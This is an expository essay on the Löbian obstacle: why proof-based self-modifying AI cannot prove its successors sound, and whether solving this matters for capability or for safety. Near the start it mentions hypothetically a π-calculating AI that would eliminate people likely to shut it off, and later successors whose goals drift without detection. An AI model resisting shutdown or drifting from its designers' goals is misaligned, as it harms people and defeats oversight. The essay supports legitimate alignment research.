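# Is solving the Löbian obstacle necessary for capable AI, or only for safe AI?

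## The question and the terms it needs

The Löbian obstacle, or Löbstacle, is a difficulty in the theory of self-improving artificial intelligence. It arises when an AI that acts only on formal proofs considers replacing itself with a new version that reasons in the same way. Because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, the AI cannot prove that the new version will act well. The mathematics is not in dispute, but people disagree about how important it is. On one view, an AI that cannot get past the obstacle will never improve itself to superhuman ability, so powerful AI requires a solution. On the other, an AI can become powerful without a solution, but nobody will have good reason to expect it to keep the goals its designers gave it.

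Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves its own ability to make further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning recursive self-improvement fast enough to carry AI far beyond human ability. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

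That condition became the main concern of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that based its research on Good's idea. MIRI interviewed Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had attended two of its workshops, in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Fallenstein set a lower starting point than Good did, saying that an AI as good as a human at AI research would be enough to start the process. To show what might go wrong, Fallenstein described a computer with the goal of calculating as many digits of π as possible. It would have a use for the atoms in human bodies and a reason to remove anyone likely to switch it off.

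A rewrite is one step of self-modification, and the successor is the system that an agent builds, or turns itself into, by that step. A system has goal stability if it keeps its original goals through all its rewrites. Fallenstein imagined there might be billions of rewrites. Goal stability does not guarantee safety, since a π-calculating machine with perfectly stable goals would stay dangerous forever. But a machine that starts with good goals and loses them is no better. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, therefore treats the first agent's reasoning about its own future versions as one part of aligning an intelligence explosion with human interests.

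### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite chain of such derivations. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), which is used to reason about whole numbers. Logicians can encode PA's sentences and proofs as numbers, which lets PA express facts about its own proofs. For example, "PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4" becomes a statement of arithmetic.

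A statement is provable in PA if it can be derived from PA's axioms, and true if it describes the numbers correctly. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians believe that PA is sound, and it would be convenient if PA could prove this. The claim breaks up into a collection of statements of the form "if PA proves P, then P is true", one for each P. Logicians call this collection a soundness schema.

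Löb's theorem determines which of these statements PA can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that the logician Leon Henkin asked a related question in 1952, about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb answered it three years later. His theorem is that if a sufficiently strong formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. So PA can prove this statement only when it can prove P itself.

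*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) uses the statement 1 + 2 = 5 as an example. Anyone who believes PA is sound will accept the sentence "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", because PA never proves that 1 + 2 = 5, so the "if" part never applies. Yet PA cannot prove this sentence. If it could, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5.

For a false statement like 1 + 2 = 5, Löb's theorem reduces to Gödel's older second incompleteness theorem. PA can already refute 1 + 2 = 5, so proving within PA that any PA proof of it would be correct would amount to proving that PA never contradicts itself. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states Gödel's theorem as the result that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem also covers statements that nobody has settled, such as Yudkowsky's second example, Goldbach's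 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a mathematician showed within PA that any PA proof of the conjecture would be correct, they could turn that into a proof of the conjecture itself.

None of this is a reason to doubt PA. The theorem limits what a sound system can prove about its own soundness.

### An AI that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein's toy AI shows why a fact about arithmetic might matter to a machine. It is a proof-based agent, meaning that its designers program it to take an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a "good" outcome. This rule seems at first to keep the AI's goals stable, because the AI cannot prove that giving itself bad goals leads to a good outcome.

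Now suppose that the AI considers building a successor with more computing power, the same goal and the same rule. The AI should be able to approve this successor, because the successor will take an action only after proving that it leads to a good outcome. But to conclude that an action is good because the successor has proved it good, the AI needs the soundness schema for the system in which the successor does its proofs. If that is the AI's own system, Löb's theorem implies that the AI can prove instances of the schema only for actions that it has already proved good by itself. An AI that had to check all of its successor's actions beforehand would gain little by building a smarter one.

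The Löbian obstacle is the inability of a proof-based agent to approve a successor that relies on proofs in the same or a stronger system. Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Löbstacle*, reaches the same conclusion by considering an AI that wants to add axioms so that it can prove more. The AI must first prove that the enlarged system is consistent, but this would also prove the consistency of its current system, which Gödel showed it cannot do. Such an AI can approve only a strictly weaker successor, which is of little use to a machine trying to improve.

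The toy AI lacks self-trust, which is an agent's justified reliance on its own future reasoning, or on a successor's similar reasoning. How much of an obstacle this is depends on what counts as justification. The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* takes trust to mean a formal proof that the other agent's conclusions will be true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a much weaker standard, under which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Löb's theorem applies directly to trust as proof, but whether it applies to the weaker kind depends on how the agent reasons.

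Researchers studied the toy model as the simplest setting in which the difficulty appears, not as a design for a practical AI. Fallenstein told MIRI that a practical AI would be uncertain about many things and would have to reason with probabilities. How far the derivation carries over to other kinds of agent is a mathematical question.

### The disagreement of June 2013

The June 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* invited comments on a draft paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the problem. Their term "tiling" describes a decision rule that approves successors using the same rule and goal, generation after generation, as one tile repeats across a floor. In the comments Wei Dai, who had earlier introduced updateless decision theory, an influential account of rational choice, asked why the paper framed the problem as one of self-modification.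 He argued that planning requires an agent to predict its own behaviour, so the problem looked to him more like a question of AI capability than of safety, and he wondered whether publicising it was wise. Fallenstein, reasoning from the fact that evolution had produced human minds, replied that a solution was probably necessary for safety but "only possibly helpful for AI capability".

### Four claims

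The two of them were debating more than one proposition. At least four are in play, and evidence for one can leave another untouched.

1. A solution is necessary for capability: without one, no AI can become superhumanly capable by improving itself. This is the capability claim.
2. A solution is helpful for capability. AI could get there without one, but developers who had one would get there sooner or at less cost.
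3. A solution is necessary for a safe outcome. Without one, every AI that goes through an intelligence explosion ends badly.
4. A solution is necessary for a guarantee of a safe outcome. Some AI might come through with its goals intact, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

The safety claim is that self-improving AI needs a solution to the Löbian obstacle to be safe. This can mean either the claim about outcomes or the claim about guarantees, and people who use the phrase often don't say which they mean.

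Suppose a laboratory's AI rewrites itself ten thousand times. The engineers run each version on a large set of test tasks and keep whichever scores best, without proving anything about any of them. The last version is superhuman and still pursues the goals that the engineers gave the first. This history would refute the capability claim, and also the claim that a safe outcome requires a solution. It would not refute the claim about guarantees, because before the run the engineers had no way to tell this ending from one in which version 6,000 picked up a different goal that their tests didn't reveal. So one can consistently think that AI will become superhuman without a solution, and may even turn out well, but that only a solution would justify counting on a good outcome.

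Suppose instead that the last version is superhuman and its goals have changed. The capability claim fails again, and the claim about outcomes gains some support, though one bad outcome does not show that every such run must end badly.

If a safe outcome is impossible without a solution, then so is a guarantee of safety, but a guarantee could require a solution even if a safe outcome does not. Similarly, a solution that is necessary for capable AI would also help people build it, but a solution could help without being necessary. Dai's worry about publicity requires only that a solution be helpful. If a solution would speed up AI even modestly, then publishing work on it has a downside, even if capable AI could be built without one.

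"Guarantee" here means very high confidence that is well founded and available in advance, not certainty. Fallenstein acknowledged to MIRI that a cosmic ray can always hit a transistor. A proof can establish how a program behaves on an ideal computer, but a real one also requires probabilistic reasoning and error correction. The *Tiling Agents* post likewise offers no hope of absolute safety. Its aim is that no rewrite should add a substantial new risk of catastrophe. The guarantee also covers only the survival of the goals, and none of the four claims is that solving the obstacle would be sufficient for safety.

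Fallenstein rejected the capability claim but thought the safety claim was probably true. Fallenstein also saw a fair chance that a clean reflective decision theory (an account of rational choice that still works when an agent reasons about its own reasoning and may change it) would help people build AI. It is less clear which version of the safety claim Fallenstein had in mind. The thread says a solution looked necessary "for reaching AI safety at all", which suggests the version about outcomes. Much of the reasoning in the interview is about how anyone could become extremely confident in a rewrite, which bears more directly on the version about guarantees. Dai leaned towards the capability claim because he thought any project that set off an intelligence explosion would have to solve the planning problem somehow, and he did not see why the same solution would not work for self-modification.

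### Three meanings of "solved"

Dai's "somehow" points to a second ambiguity, about who does the solving and when.

MIRI planned for people to solve the problem beforehand and build the solution into the first self-improving AI. Fallenstein feared that if researchers waited until they understood how advanced AI would work, too little time would remain before the intelligence explosion.

The AI might also solve the problem later. Dai asked in the thread: if humans, who have no built-in solution, can create an AI that has one, why not build a safe AI without a solution and let it find one while designing its own successor? Even if the capability claim is true and no AI gets far without a solution, human researchers could still ignore the problem, because an AI as able as they are would work it out when it needed to. The timing matters more for safety because, as Fallenstein observed, the resulting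 superintelligence would have whatever values the AI had when it found the solution.

A different design might also make the problem irrelevant. The most likely candidate is an agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join his work on tiling, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach largely for this reason. Fallenstein had been more cautious. Löb's theorem is one of a family of results about self-reference, and Fallenstein expected similar arguments to cause problems for simple-minded probabilistic reasoners too. These positions are fairly close, since escaping the theorem removes a reason for distrust without providing a reason for trust. Demski and colleagues had to look for positive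 results separately, and they describe the ones they found as sketches.

A second design uses a fixed verifier, a checking component that the system is never allowed to rewrite, so the system never has to decide whether to trust a new one. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* proposed something similar, a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm beneath an AI that could still become very powerful. Demski replied that when nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement.

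In the *Tiling Agents* thread, Fallenstein used "solution" to mean a framework, free of the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent goes on following a given goal after a very large number of self-modifications. A laboratory that reached superhuman AI by trial and error would not have found such a framework, and might never have needed one to get there. If "solution" instead covered anything that works, the capability claim would be true by definition, because every AI that improved itself to superhuman ability would count as having solved the obstacle, and no experiment could count against the claim.

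## What Löb's theorem proves about agents that act on proofs

In the draft paper that Dai and Fallenstein were arguing about, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave their agent a deterministic world, complete knowledge of that world, and a goal that every outcome either meets or misses. If the agent still cannot approve a successor under such favourable conditions, the reason cannot be bad luck or missing information.

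### The derivation

The argument needs a few symbols.

- A is the agent, and B is the successor that A is considering building.
- T is the formal system in which both of them write their proofs. It could be PA, or the stronger system ZFC, the standard foundation of modern mathematics.
- x is any action open to B, and do(x) is the statement that B performs x.
- G is the statement that the outcome is acceptable. The draft accepts an outcome if it meets the goal or if nothing of consequence happens, so a successor that finds no proof and sits still does no harm.
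- P → Q means "if P, then Q".
- □P is the statement that T proves P.

P and □P are different claims, and the argument turns on whether A can justify moving from the second to the first.

1. A performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. B follows the same rule.
2. Building B is one of A's possible actions, so A needs a proof that building B leads to G.
3. A can read B's program and confirm that B never acts without first checking a proof. So T proves, for every x, that do(x) → □(do(x) → G). In words: if B performs x, then T proves that performing x leads to an acceptable outcome.
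4. A needs more than this. It needs T to prove, for every x, that do(x) → G. In words: whatever B does, the outcome will be acceptable.
5. Step 3 ends with the existence of a proof, and step 4 ends with an outcome. To get from one to the other, A needs T to prove □(do(x) → G) → (do(x) → G) for every x. This is the part of T's soundness schema that concerns B's actions.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves the statement in step 5 for a given x only if T already proves do(x) → G for that x.

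So A can finish the argument only by checking each of B's possible actions itself. The draft rules this out with its Vingean principle, which requires A to reason about B's actions only in general terms.

A more careful choice of statement in step 5 would not avoid Löb's theorem, because the theorem's proof works for any statement P. Suppose T proves □P → P. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". T then proves P as follows.

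1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves what L says, namely □L → P.
2. T can also check its own proof of L, so T proves □L.
3. Putting these together, T proves P. So □L → □P.
4. By assumption □P → P, so □L → P.
5. But "□L → P" is just what L says, so T has now proved L.
6. T can check that proof too, which gives □L, and line 4 then gives P.

The only thing the proof assumed about P was that T proves □P → P, and it ended with a proof of P.

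Designers might try adding T's soundness schema to T as extra axioms. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains that logicians can construct a system that contains its own soundness schema, but it would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. Because an inconsistent system proves everything, an agent using it could find a proof in favour of any action, including the worst one available.

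Two systems cannot prove each other consistent either. A commenter in the *Tiling Agents* thread suggested a pair, U and V, in which each proves the other consistent but not itself. A second commenter pointed out that this fails. U can prove that V proves U consistent. If U contained a contradiction, V could prove this by checking U's proofs, and V would then be inconsistent. But U proves that V is consistent, so U can also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system. The first commenter withdrew the suggestion.

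### Uncertainty about the world does not help

An agent with complete knowledge of its world is unrealistic. Fallenstein and Soares checked, for one kind of agent, whether the trouble goes away when the agent has to deal in probabilities. Their agent makes an observation and chooses an action by its expected utility, a number between 0 and 1 that averages over the ways the world might turn out.

The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", an intelligent component that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof, in T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the fallback. Anyone who believes what T proves can see that this agent will do at least as well as the fallback, however unreliable the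 suggester is.

Suppose the suggested action is to rewrite the agent into a new one with the same structure. To show that the rewrite is worthwhile, T must prove that the action installs the successor, that the successor's fallback is no worse than the old one, and that whatever the successor chooses will be at least as good as its own fallback. The first two are facts about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume an environment in which they hold. The third again requires the move from "T proves that this action is better" to "this action is better", because the successor departs from its fallback only when it has a valid proof.

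With probabilities added, the theorems were about expected utilities instead of outcomes, but the same step was still forbidden. So Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning helps an AI only if it assigns probabilities to its own conclusions. It does not help an AI that is unsure about the weather but still requires proof about its successor.

### Descending trust

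Löb's theorem allows a system to prove that a weaker system is sound, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered giving each agent a slightly stronger system than its successor's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema for Tₙ.

An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ contains the statement "if T₂ proves P, then P" for every P, which makes step 5 of the derivation valid. By the same argument, the successor can approve a third agent that uses T₁, and the third can approve a fourth that uses T₀. T₀ is just ZFC, which contains no soundness schema that would let the fourth agent use this argument to approve another agent with ZFC's full strength, so the sequence stops after three rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares start from T₇ and get seven rewrites. They write that this solution "does not seem particularly satisfactory".

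Participants in the thread called the effect "telomere shortening", after the caps on chromosomes that lose a little length each time a cell divides. Starting from an infinite level doesn't remove it. Suppose the first agent uses a system that combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest. It can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one. If it chooses level one million, its descendants count down from there. The ordinal numbers extend counting past the finite numbers, so the first agent could start at a higher infinite level, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

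Each rewrite also reduces what the agent can prove. A standard example uses PA as T₀ and concerns the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new heads after every cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove it for all heights, because it can prove that PA has a proof for each height and, unlike PA, can infer that what those proofs conclude is true. So when an agent using T₁ hands over to a successor using T₀, the successor can't prove the result for all hydras.

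Descending trust would perhaps not hurt a real machine much at first. The rule for getting from one rung to the next is always the same, so a designer can define the billionth system in hardly more space than the third. There is also no special reason to distrust the higher rungs, since Fallenstein and Soares note that the assumption mathematicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent also implies that every Tₙ is consistent. An agent that began a billion rungs up could make a billion rewrites, and its last successor would still have all of ZFC, which is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. If only rewrites used up rungs, descending trust would be a weak basis for the capability claim.

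Rewrites may not be the only decisions that need justification. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that decides to leave its code alone has in effect rewritten itself into an identical agent, so it needs the same justification as for any other rewrite. It cannot have that justification, because the identical agent uses the same proof system. To justify continuing to run, the agent would have to move down a rung, to a weaker system, at each decision. At a million decisions a second, a billion rungs would last about seventeen minutes.

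A commenter in the *Tiling Agents* thread argued that an agent that chooses successors by their consequences should consider what happens to later generations. It should therefore foresee the shortening and prefer a successor that avoids it. The commenter could not say what such a successor would look like, and called that "a mystery".

### An agent that cannot justify staying switched on

Dai had found a related problem that involves no rewriting. Suppose an agent using T acts twice, once today and once tomorrow. Today it can switch itself off, in which case nothing further happens, or it can stay on and let tomorrow's self choose an action. Tomorrow's self will have the same program, so it too will act only if it has a proof in T that the action is better than nothing.

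To justify staying on, today's self must prove that tomorrow's action will be no worse than doing nothing. It can prove that tomorrow's self will have a proof of this, but it cannot conclude that the proof will be correct, for the reason given in step 5 of the derivation. The agent therefore cannot prove that tomorrow's self won't derive a contradiction, use it to "prove" that a catastrophic action is good, and take that action.

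The agent also cannot prove that switching off is the better choice, because if T is sound, it isn't. The agent therefore reaches no verdict, which Dai called the "can't decide whether or not to commit suicide" problem in the thread. It then follows whatever default its designers wrote, either stopping or carrying on without the justification that its rule was supposed to supply.

Dai added that the draft's rule made things worse because it accepts any action that leads either to the goal or to nothing of consequence. Switching off leads to nothing of consequence, so the rule permits it immediately. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that a rule that permits shutdown is a different fault from self-distrust that requires it, and added that one of Fallenstein's constructions removes an agent's distrust of its offspring, while an agent's trust in itself was still under study.

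This problem makes the obstacle look like a capability problem. Nearly every plan includes a step that the planner leaves for later. Buying a train ticket today, for example, makes sense only if the buyer expects to use it tomorrow. This is why Dai thought that an AI stopped by the obstacle would be incapable of "even the simplest kind of planning", and an AI that cannot make a two-step plan will not become superhuman.

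Dai's problem doesn't arise for proof-based agents in every case. If the world is simple and tomorrow's reasoning is short, today's self can run that reasoning now and check the action it produces, because T can prove what a finished calculation outputs. The problem remains only when tomorrow's self will think for longer than today's self can, or will know things that today's self doesn't, though these are the usual reasons for putting off a decision.

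The other limit comes from the rule itself. Today's self gets stuck because it requires proof that tomorrow's self will behave. If it could accept strong evidence, such as a long history of sensible behaviour, it could buy the ticket. The failure of planning is therefore serious for an agent built to the draft's specification, but how serious it is for AI in general depends on whether a capable AI would need to be so strict.

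### The Gödel machine

A well-known design from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) is just as strict. It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Serious Science's lecture text *Gödel Machine* describes such machines as formalising, "in a certain sense", Good's remarks on an intelligence explosion. If proof-based self-improvement could give a machine superhuman ability, it would probably work roughly this way.

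The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's utility function, which adds up expected reward over the machine's remaining lifetime and accounts for the resources that computation uses.

The searcher looks for a piece of rewriting code, which Schmidhuber calls "switchprog", and a proof that running it now will bring higher utility than leaving the machine's code as it is. He calls the statement to be proved the target theorem. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

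Schmidhuber showed that this rule takes into account better rewrites the machine might find later. A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching, so the value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite. If the machine proves that a rewrite beats leaving the code alone, it has therefore also proved that the rewrite beats waiting for a better one. In this sense he calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to what the machine can prove.

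He also knew that Gödel's theorem would limit the machine, which must skip any improvement whose value it cannot prove. He wrote that these restrictions "should not worry us", because humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists.

Fallenstein and Soares disagree about how serious the problem is. They describe a Gödel machine as a suggester and verifier whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine, and they find that it encounters the Löbian obstacle in two ways.

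The first arises when the machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same system. It cannot prove that this system is consistent, so it cannot use the successor's proofs as a reason to expect good results. It could accept only successors with weaker systems, which is descending trust again.

The second comes from the comparison in the target theorem. To approve any rewrite, the machine must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than staying the same. But the machine cannot prove that its own system is consistent, and an inconsistent machine will accept a proof of anything. It therefore cannot rule out that, if it stays the same, a lucky suggestion could lead it to accept the best possible policy, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is better. Dai's agent had the opposite problem, because it could not rule out that its future self would do something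 terrible.

Schmidhuber's reassurance doesn't fit these cases well. When a machine considers a successor that is plainly as good as itself and faster, humans can approve the rewrite because they believe that T is sound, much as they approved the first machine. Fallenstein and Soares want the AI to be able to justify its successor by the same argument that its designers used to justify the AI. Schmidhuber could answer that the designers should write their belief in T's soundness into the machine's axioms. That would work only once, because the machine would then be using T₁ and its successor would have to use the weaker T₀.

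They conclude only that their proof, which justifies a whole class of rewrites by one general argument, does not work for Gödel machines, not that Gödel machines never rewrite themselves. A machine with a short life in a simple world might still calculate directly what its unchanged code would do and find a particular rewrite that does better. But a general-purpose machine needs the general argument, since it cannot calculate the whole future of every version of itself.

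Yudkowsky had a separate complaint about the design. When he introduced the draft, he wrote that there was still no good rule for how an agent with limited computing power should approve rewrites. Such an agent cannot maximise, accepting anything good enough is too weak a standard, and Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping one program for another is "underspecified". This problem is unrelated to Löb's theorem, so solving the Löbian obstacle would not fix it.

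### How far the theorem reaches

Löb's theorem holds without exception wherever its assumptions are met. More speed, more memory or better engineering would not get a proof-based agent past the obstacle, and no experiment could overturn the result.

Löb's theorem doesn't establish which machines act on proofs. A sceptical commenter in the *Tiling Agents* thread gave two examples of self-improving systems: the Chinese economy, which is in a sense a powerful process that improves itself, and a chess program that tracks which of its rules of thumb lead to wins and adjusts them. Neither acts on proofs or needs a soundness schema. The commenter thought there might be something like ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, and saw no argument for singling out the one that acts on proofs.

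Yudkowsky replied that he would also be interested in a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping its basic prices constant, because it would approach the preservation of goals from a completely different angle. In his view, the purpose of a first formal model is to let people say exactly what it fails to do. The draft let him identify one such failure. Logical proof is monotonic, meaning that new axioms never invalidate an old proof, so a verifier can check a suggested proof without considering what the suggester left out. Probabilistic arguments are not monotonic, because new evidence can turn a good bet into a bad one. Dividing the work between a suggester and a verifier therefore fails for an agent whose reasoning is entirely probabilistic, and the draft does not solve this problem.

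This reply supports using the model as a starting point for research, but gives no reason to expect that capable AI will resemble it. Fallenstein and Soares do offer reasons, though they concede that an agent that reasons about its environment through formal logic is unrealistic. Logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they think self-improving AIs will probably use some form of it whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. They also expect many of the same difficulties to recur without proofs, and cite a probabilistic system that was designed to avoid the obstacle but turned out to have a closely related flaw.

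The first of these reasons supports the safety claim better than the capability claim, because it applies to an AI that requires very high confidence in its successor. Löb's theorem does not limit an AI that simply tries a rewrite and checks whether its test scores go up, since that AI doesn't need a proof. The capability claim therefore also requires that no AI can improve itself very far by such testing, which is an engineering claim that no result in logic can settle.

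When a commenter pressed him, Yudkowsky denied that the draft meant "We think this Godelian difficulty will block AI". He also denied that its formalism would suit an actual AI, or that a realistic self-modifying agent would be a scaled-up version of it. His claims about safety were modest too. He wrote that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the problem would bring anyone closer to building a friendly AI, and that people able to build one might resolve the difficulty as a side effect of doing something else.

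Yudkowsky's positive argument was an analogy with chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who couldn't describe perfect play even with unlimited computing power would be confused about the game and have no hope of building a program that plays it on a real machine. Likewise, he argued, anyone who cannot answer the draft's simple questions must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. The word "stable" limits the argument to AI that keeps its goals, and he acknowledged that nobody can be certain the analogy holds even there.

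## Constructions that restore some self-trust, and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft described some ways around the obstacle, and logicians and AI researchers have since added others. No consistent system can prove its own soundness, so all of these constructions provide a weaker guarantee. Some keep formal proof but restrict what an agent can conclude from its successor's proofs. Others forbid changes to one part of the agent, or replace proof with probability.

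### Trust up to an unspecified bound

Under descending trust, each agent uses a weaker proof system than its parent, and only a finite number of rewrites are possible because the designers had to choose a starting level. Fallenstein found a way to leave that level unspecified. The draft calls this parametric polymorphism, the programming term for code that works the same way on many types of data.

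One construction extends a sound system T to a system Tκ by adding a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For each statement P, Tκ also has an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and Tκ proves P, then P is true when κ − 1 replaces κ.

Anyone who believes T can see that Tκ is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, because their condition fails. If κ is 1, they amount to the claim that Tκ's theorems are true when κ is 0, which follows from the previous case. The case of 2 follows from the case of 1, and so on.

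Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has a proof in Tκ that the action will be safe for κ steps, and it wants to build a successor that uses the same system and rule.

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which anything can go wrong, so building the successor is trivially safe.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only when Tκ proves that its action is safe for κ steps. By the new axioms, the action really is safe for κ − 1 steps.
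3. The parent checks directly that the step of building the successor is harmless. That step and the successor's κ − 1 steps add up to κ.

The parent loses a step in the middle of the argument, as it would under descending trust, but regains it at the end. The successor is as strong as the parent and can approve a third agent in the same way, so the number of generations is unlimited.

In return, the agent cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it could also prove that everything Tκ proves about ordinary arithmetic is true, and by Löb's theorem Tκ would be inconsistent. The agent can therefore pursue only goals that amount to avoiding something for κ steps. Preventing a reactor meltdown has this form, and so does meeting a deadline, because missing it is a failure at a definite step. Curing a disease eventually, with no deadline, does not. The agent's ordinary reasoning is also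 limited. If its successor reports a proof of a theorem about prime numbers, the agent can conclude only that the theorem holds if κ is greater than 0, and it can never remove that condition.

For a proof-based agent with a suitable goal, parametric polymorphism would help with both capability and safety. The agent could keep improving itself, and designers who know that Tκ is sound for every κ could conclude that no generation would do what they built the first one to avoid. It also doesn't assume unlimited computation, since a proof in Tκ is no harder to check than a proof in T. But it doesn't help an AI that cannot express its goals and knowledge of the world in a formal system.

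### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, but a sequence of formal systems doesn't need to follow the ordinals. Fallenstein also found an endless sequence in which each system proves the next one consistent. In one version, each system Uₙ is PA plus the axiom that if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. Uₙ can check the condition by going through the numbers one at a time. If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every n, so every Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

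The reference to ZFC keeps this from being circular, even though each system's consistency seems to depend on the next. If ZFC contained a contradiction, encoded by the number one million, then from that point on the extra axioms would have no effect and the systems would be as safe as PA. The system just before would add only the true statement that one of these safe systems is consistent, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier system, back to U₀. So ZFC can prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, every Uₙ is consistent. If some Uₙ were inconsistent, ZFC could confirm this by checking the contradiction, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can do that only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, all of the systems are.

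Proving the next system consistent is weaker than proving it sound, but it is enough when the goal is to avoid something forever. Suppose U₁ proves that a disaster never happens, in a world simple enough for an agent to calculate each step. If a disaster did happen at step 500, U₁ could prove that too and would be inconsistent. An agent using U₀ can prove that U₁ is consistent, so it can rely on U₁'s proof. Each agent with such a goal can therefore approve the next one, in an endless chain.

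Designers would want more than this for a goal the agent has to achieve. Each system would have to prove the next one sound, including its theorems about what will eventually happen. Yudkowsky's 2013 procrastination paradox shows that such a chain proves falsehoods.

An agent has to press a button, and it does not matter when. Each day it waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise it presses the button itself. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait because it has proved that a later agent will. Today's formal system proves that tomorrow's is sound, so in the second case, too, a later agent will press the button. Today's agent has now proved that the button will be pressed later, so it waits. Every later agent can make the same argument, so none of them ever presses the button.

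Every agent here has proved something false. The systems may be consistent, but they are unsound, and a goal that depends on them is put off forever. A deadline removes the problem, since the agent on the last day has no other agent to defer to. Parametric polymorphism also avoids it, because an agent using Tκ cannot adopt an open-ended goal.

An agent that gets past Löb's theorem can therefore end up worse off than one that is stopped by it. An AI with this fault could approve successor after successor, each more capable than the last, while its task stayed undone. Fallenstein's original chain is safer because it gives the agents less trust. It supports a guarantee for goals of avoiding an outcome and doesn't need unlimited computation, but it would add little to capability beyond removing a limit that only proof-based agents face.

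### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, changed what an agent's designers allow it to act on. His machine may perform an action once it has verified some statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine cannot act on this report and must check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

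An obvious repair is to let the machine act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. This deals with the case of the assistant, but Weaver found two cases where the rule still forbids an action that seems justified. In the first, the machine can prove that A is either true or provable, but can't tell which. In the second, A is a claim about all numbers, and the machine can prove that every instance is provable but can't prove A itself.

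Weaver adds a new predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. One axiom, called capture, lets the system infer "A is assertible" from A. Another lets it infer "the general claim is assertible" from "every instance is assertible", and a third states that the system's main axioms are assertible. The system can then go through any proof line by line and conclude that each line is assertible, so it proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If the machine may act whenever it proves that A is assertible, it can act on the assistant's report and in both of the harder cases.

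Löb's theorem does not stop this because Weaver leaves out the step from "A is assertible" back to A, which he calls release. He also gives up the law of excluded middle, the rule that either a statement or its negation holds, for statements about assertibility. Release has to go because it would create a contradiction for a sentence L that amounts to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by capture and not assertible by its own content, so the system proves that L is false. With release, the system could add that if L were assertible it would be true, and conclude that L is not assertible. That conclusion is L itself, which the system has already proved false.

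The machine therefore acts on assertibility, which is weaker than truth, but its designers can still rely on it. Weaver proved that if the original system is sound, the extended one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Arithmetic can express what programs do, so this result supports a guarantee about their behavior. Acting on assertibility would also make the machine somewhat more capable, because it would no longer have to repeat its assistant's work. None of this assumes unlimited computation.

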